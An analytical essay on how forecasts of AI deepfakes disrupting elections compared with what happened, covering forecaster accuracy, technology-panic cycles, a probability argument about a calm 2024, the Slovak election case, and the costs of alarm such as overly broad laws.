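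People predicted AI progress fairly well, though they slightly underestimated it, while warnings about AI's effect on elections went well beyond what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives little support for blaming the type of forecaster. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters" with a proven record of accurate predictions. The two groups did about equally well on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear and pandemic risks that had answers by mid-2025.

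A better explanation is that forecasting harm requires more guesses than forecasting benchmark scores. A benchmark forecast depends on how good the next model will be, and people at the lab are working to raise its score. Someone predicting a stolen election also has to guess what forgers will bother to do, who will see the result and whether it will influence them. Of the forgers and their audience, only the forgers are trying to make the forecast come true.

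If this is right, harm should follow capability quickly where few people stand between the two. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) gives evidence of this. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, assessed 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The counts partly reflect how hard people looked, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 260-fold rise in one year. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. A sexual fake needs only a victim and a fraud needs only one person to believe it, so neither depends on persuading an electorate.

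### The cycle of technology panics

Simon and Altay explain why so many people made the same mistake at once using what the psychologist Amy Orben called the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics" in 2020, after the figure in Greek myth who has to push a boulder up a hill for ever. In Orben's cycle, a new technology arrives and people quickly decide that it is good or bad for society. Politicians and institutions react before anyone has evidence. Research takes years, and by the time it is ready the public has moved on to a newer technology and the argument starts again.

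Simon and Altay think several groups helped spread alarm about AI in elections. Technology companies gain when people believe their products are powerful, even dangerously so. The public came to treat computer scientists as experts on voters, a subject most of them do not study. Bold claims got attention, and politicians wanted to be seen acting while there was still time. Simon and Altay also accept that some people were sincerely afraid because they had watched others use digital tools against their own democracies, which seems a fair description of Ressa.

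Past warnings give some support to those who doubt forecasts of harm from AI disinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall that OpenAI held back a language model in 2019 partly because it feared misinformation, and that American legislators considered a bill in 1912 against retouching photographs without the subject's consent. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) lists a dozen warnings from before the 2020 vote that resemble those made in 2024. Senator Marco Rubio compared the power of a realistic fake video to that of aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons. Matt Price of the security firm ZeroFox asked people to imagine a deepfake going viral two or three days before the election. Malicious political deepfakes played hardly any part in that election. The security company Nisos had forecast this a year earlier, but almost nobody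 quoted it.

Still, the cycle explains why people exaggerate, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong in a given case. Companies would boast and politicians would posture about a real danger too. A list of past panics can also mislead if it includes only the fears that faded. Simon and Altay count the fear that radio would manipulate the masses among the manageable ones, but in Rwanda in 1994 the radio station RTLM helped incite a genocide.

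### How much one calm year can prove

The Munich Security Conference's analysts and others argue that the risk is growing, so a quiet 2024 does not settle the question. Simple arithmetic shows when this argument holds.

Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely. The alarming view is that AI creates a 50 percent chance of disaster in every big election year, and the other is that the chance is 5 percent. After one calm year, the probability of the alarming view should fall from 50 to 34 percent, and after a second, to 22 percent. If the alarming view instead put the risk at 20 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2028, a calm 2024 would lower its probability only to 46 percent, because a calm year was likely under both views.

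The reply therefore works for people who always expected the danger to come later, but not for those who predicted it for 2024, or for Newton, who wrote "soon". The later rise in AI fakes in Bangladesh and South Korea doesn't make those forecasts correct either, though it does support the prediction that there would be more AI content by the next round of elections.

### What forecasters took from Slovakia and missed elsewhere

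Many of the alarmed forecasts rested on a single case. *Beyond the deepfake hype* recounts that within about a week of the Slovak vote, journalists were calling it a "test case" and saying that "the deepfake genie is out of the bottle". By January 2024, Newton was extending it to the rest of the world. One example is weak evidence for a forecast, and forecasters picked this one because it was dramatic. They also misread it, because the exit polls that made Šimečka seem to have been robbed of victory were wrong.

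Earlier cases from outside the West would have been better guides. Meneses describes two. In Gabon in January 2019, soldiers attempted a coup after President Ali Bongo, who had not appeared in public for months, released a genuine video that they took for a fake. In Delhi in 2020, the politician Manoj Tiwari used AI to dub videos of himself. Neither case involved a forged scandal about an opponent. A forecaster who started from these cases would have expected politicians to use AI on themselves and real recordings to fall under suspicion, both of which happened in 2024.

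Forecasts sometimes overlooked evidence that was already available. GZERO Media's *Deepfake videos are a possible election threat* mentions AI voices in Pakistan and AI avatars in Indonesia only as a lead-in to calling deepfake video "almost certainly the next frontier" for the American campaign. The two Metaculus questions about G20 countries covered India and Indonesia but not Bangladesh, Pakistan or Slovakia. The other Metaculus question about 2024 concerned only the United States.

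### False alarms and missed warnings

A wrong warning can do damage even when the predicted harm doesn't occur. Raza sorted 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 and found that 389 addressed a specific kind of threat. Of those, 276 (71 percent) dealt with face-swapped or talking-head video of public figures. One dealt with sexual images that people make of classmates, colleagues and acquaintances, and none dealt with detecting a cloned voice during a live call.

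Raza blames the imbalance in research on the inherited view of the threat, but acknowledges that the search found few papers from security conferences, where work on other harms may appear. The law also explains part of the imbalance, because researchers can share videos of politicians freely but are forbidden to collect AI-made child abuse images. Better predictions in 2018 would therefore have corrected only part of it.

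A second harm of alarm about AI is that it can encourage overly broad laws. Calvet-Bademunt counts nineteen American states that had passed laws on AI in political campaigns by September 2024. A federal judge blocked one of California's, which could have applied to satire, because it acted "as a hammer instead of a scalpel". Simon and Altay add a third harm, that people who constantly hear about rigged information may stop trusting elections. They cite an American survey in which people who followed more news about AI worried more about election misinformation, although worried people may also seek out such news. They also caution against overreacting to alarming headlines, since the effect of those headlines is probably small as well.

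They also concede that overreacting may, on average, do less damage than underreacting. That depends on the precaution. If a measure would prevent a harm a hundred times as large as the burden it imposes, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that harm is above 1 percent. A phone line between fact-checkers and party offices for the last two days of a campaign might well meet that standard. A ban on realistic AI images of politicians is much harder to justify, because it restricts speech in every campaign, including those with no dangerous fakes.

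The lack of probabilities in these warnings did practical harm. An election official who reads that deepfakes are an atomic bomb cannot tell whether the chance of disaster is 1 percent or 60 percent, and would need different budgets and laws for each. Officials did not need a forecast for sexual fakes of real people or cloned voices on the phone, because victims were already reporting them.
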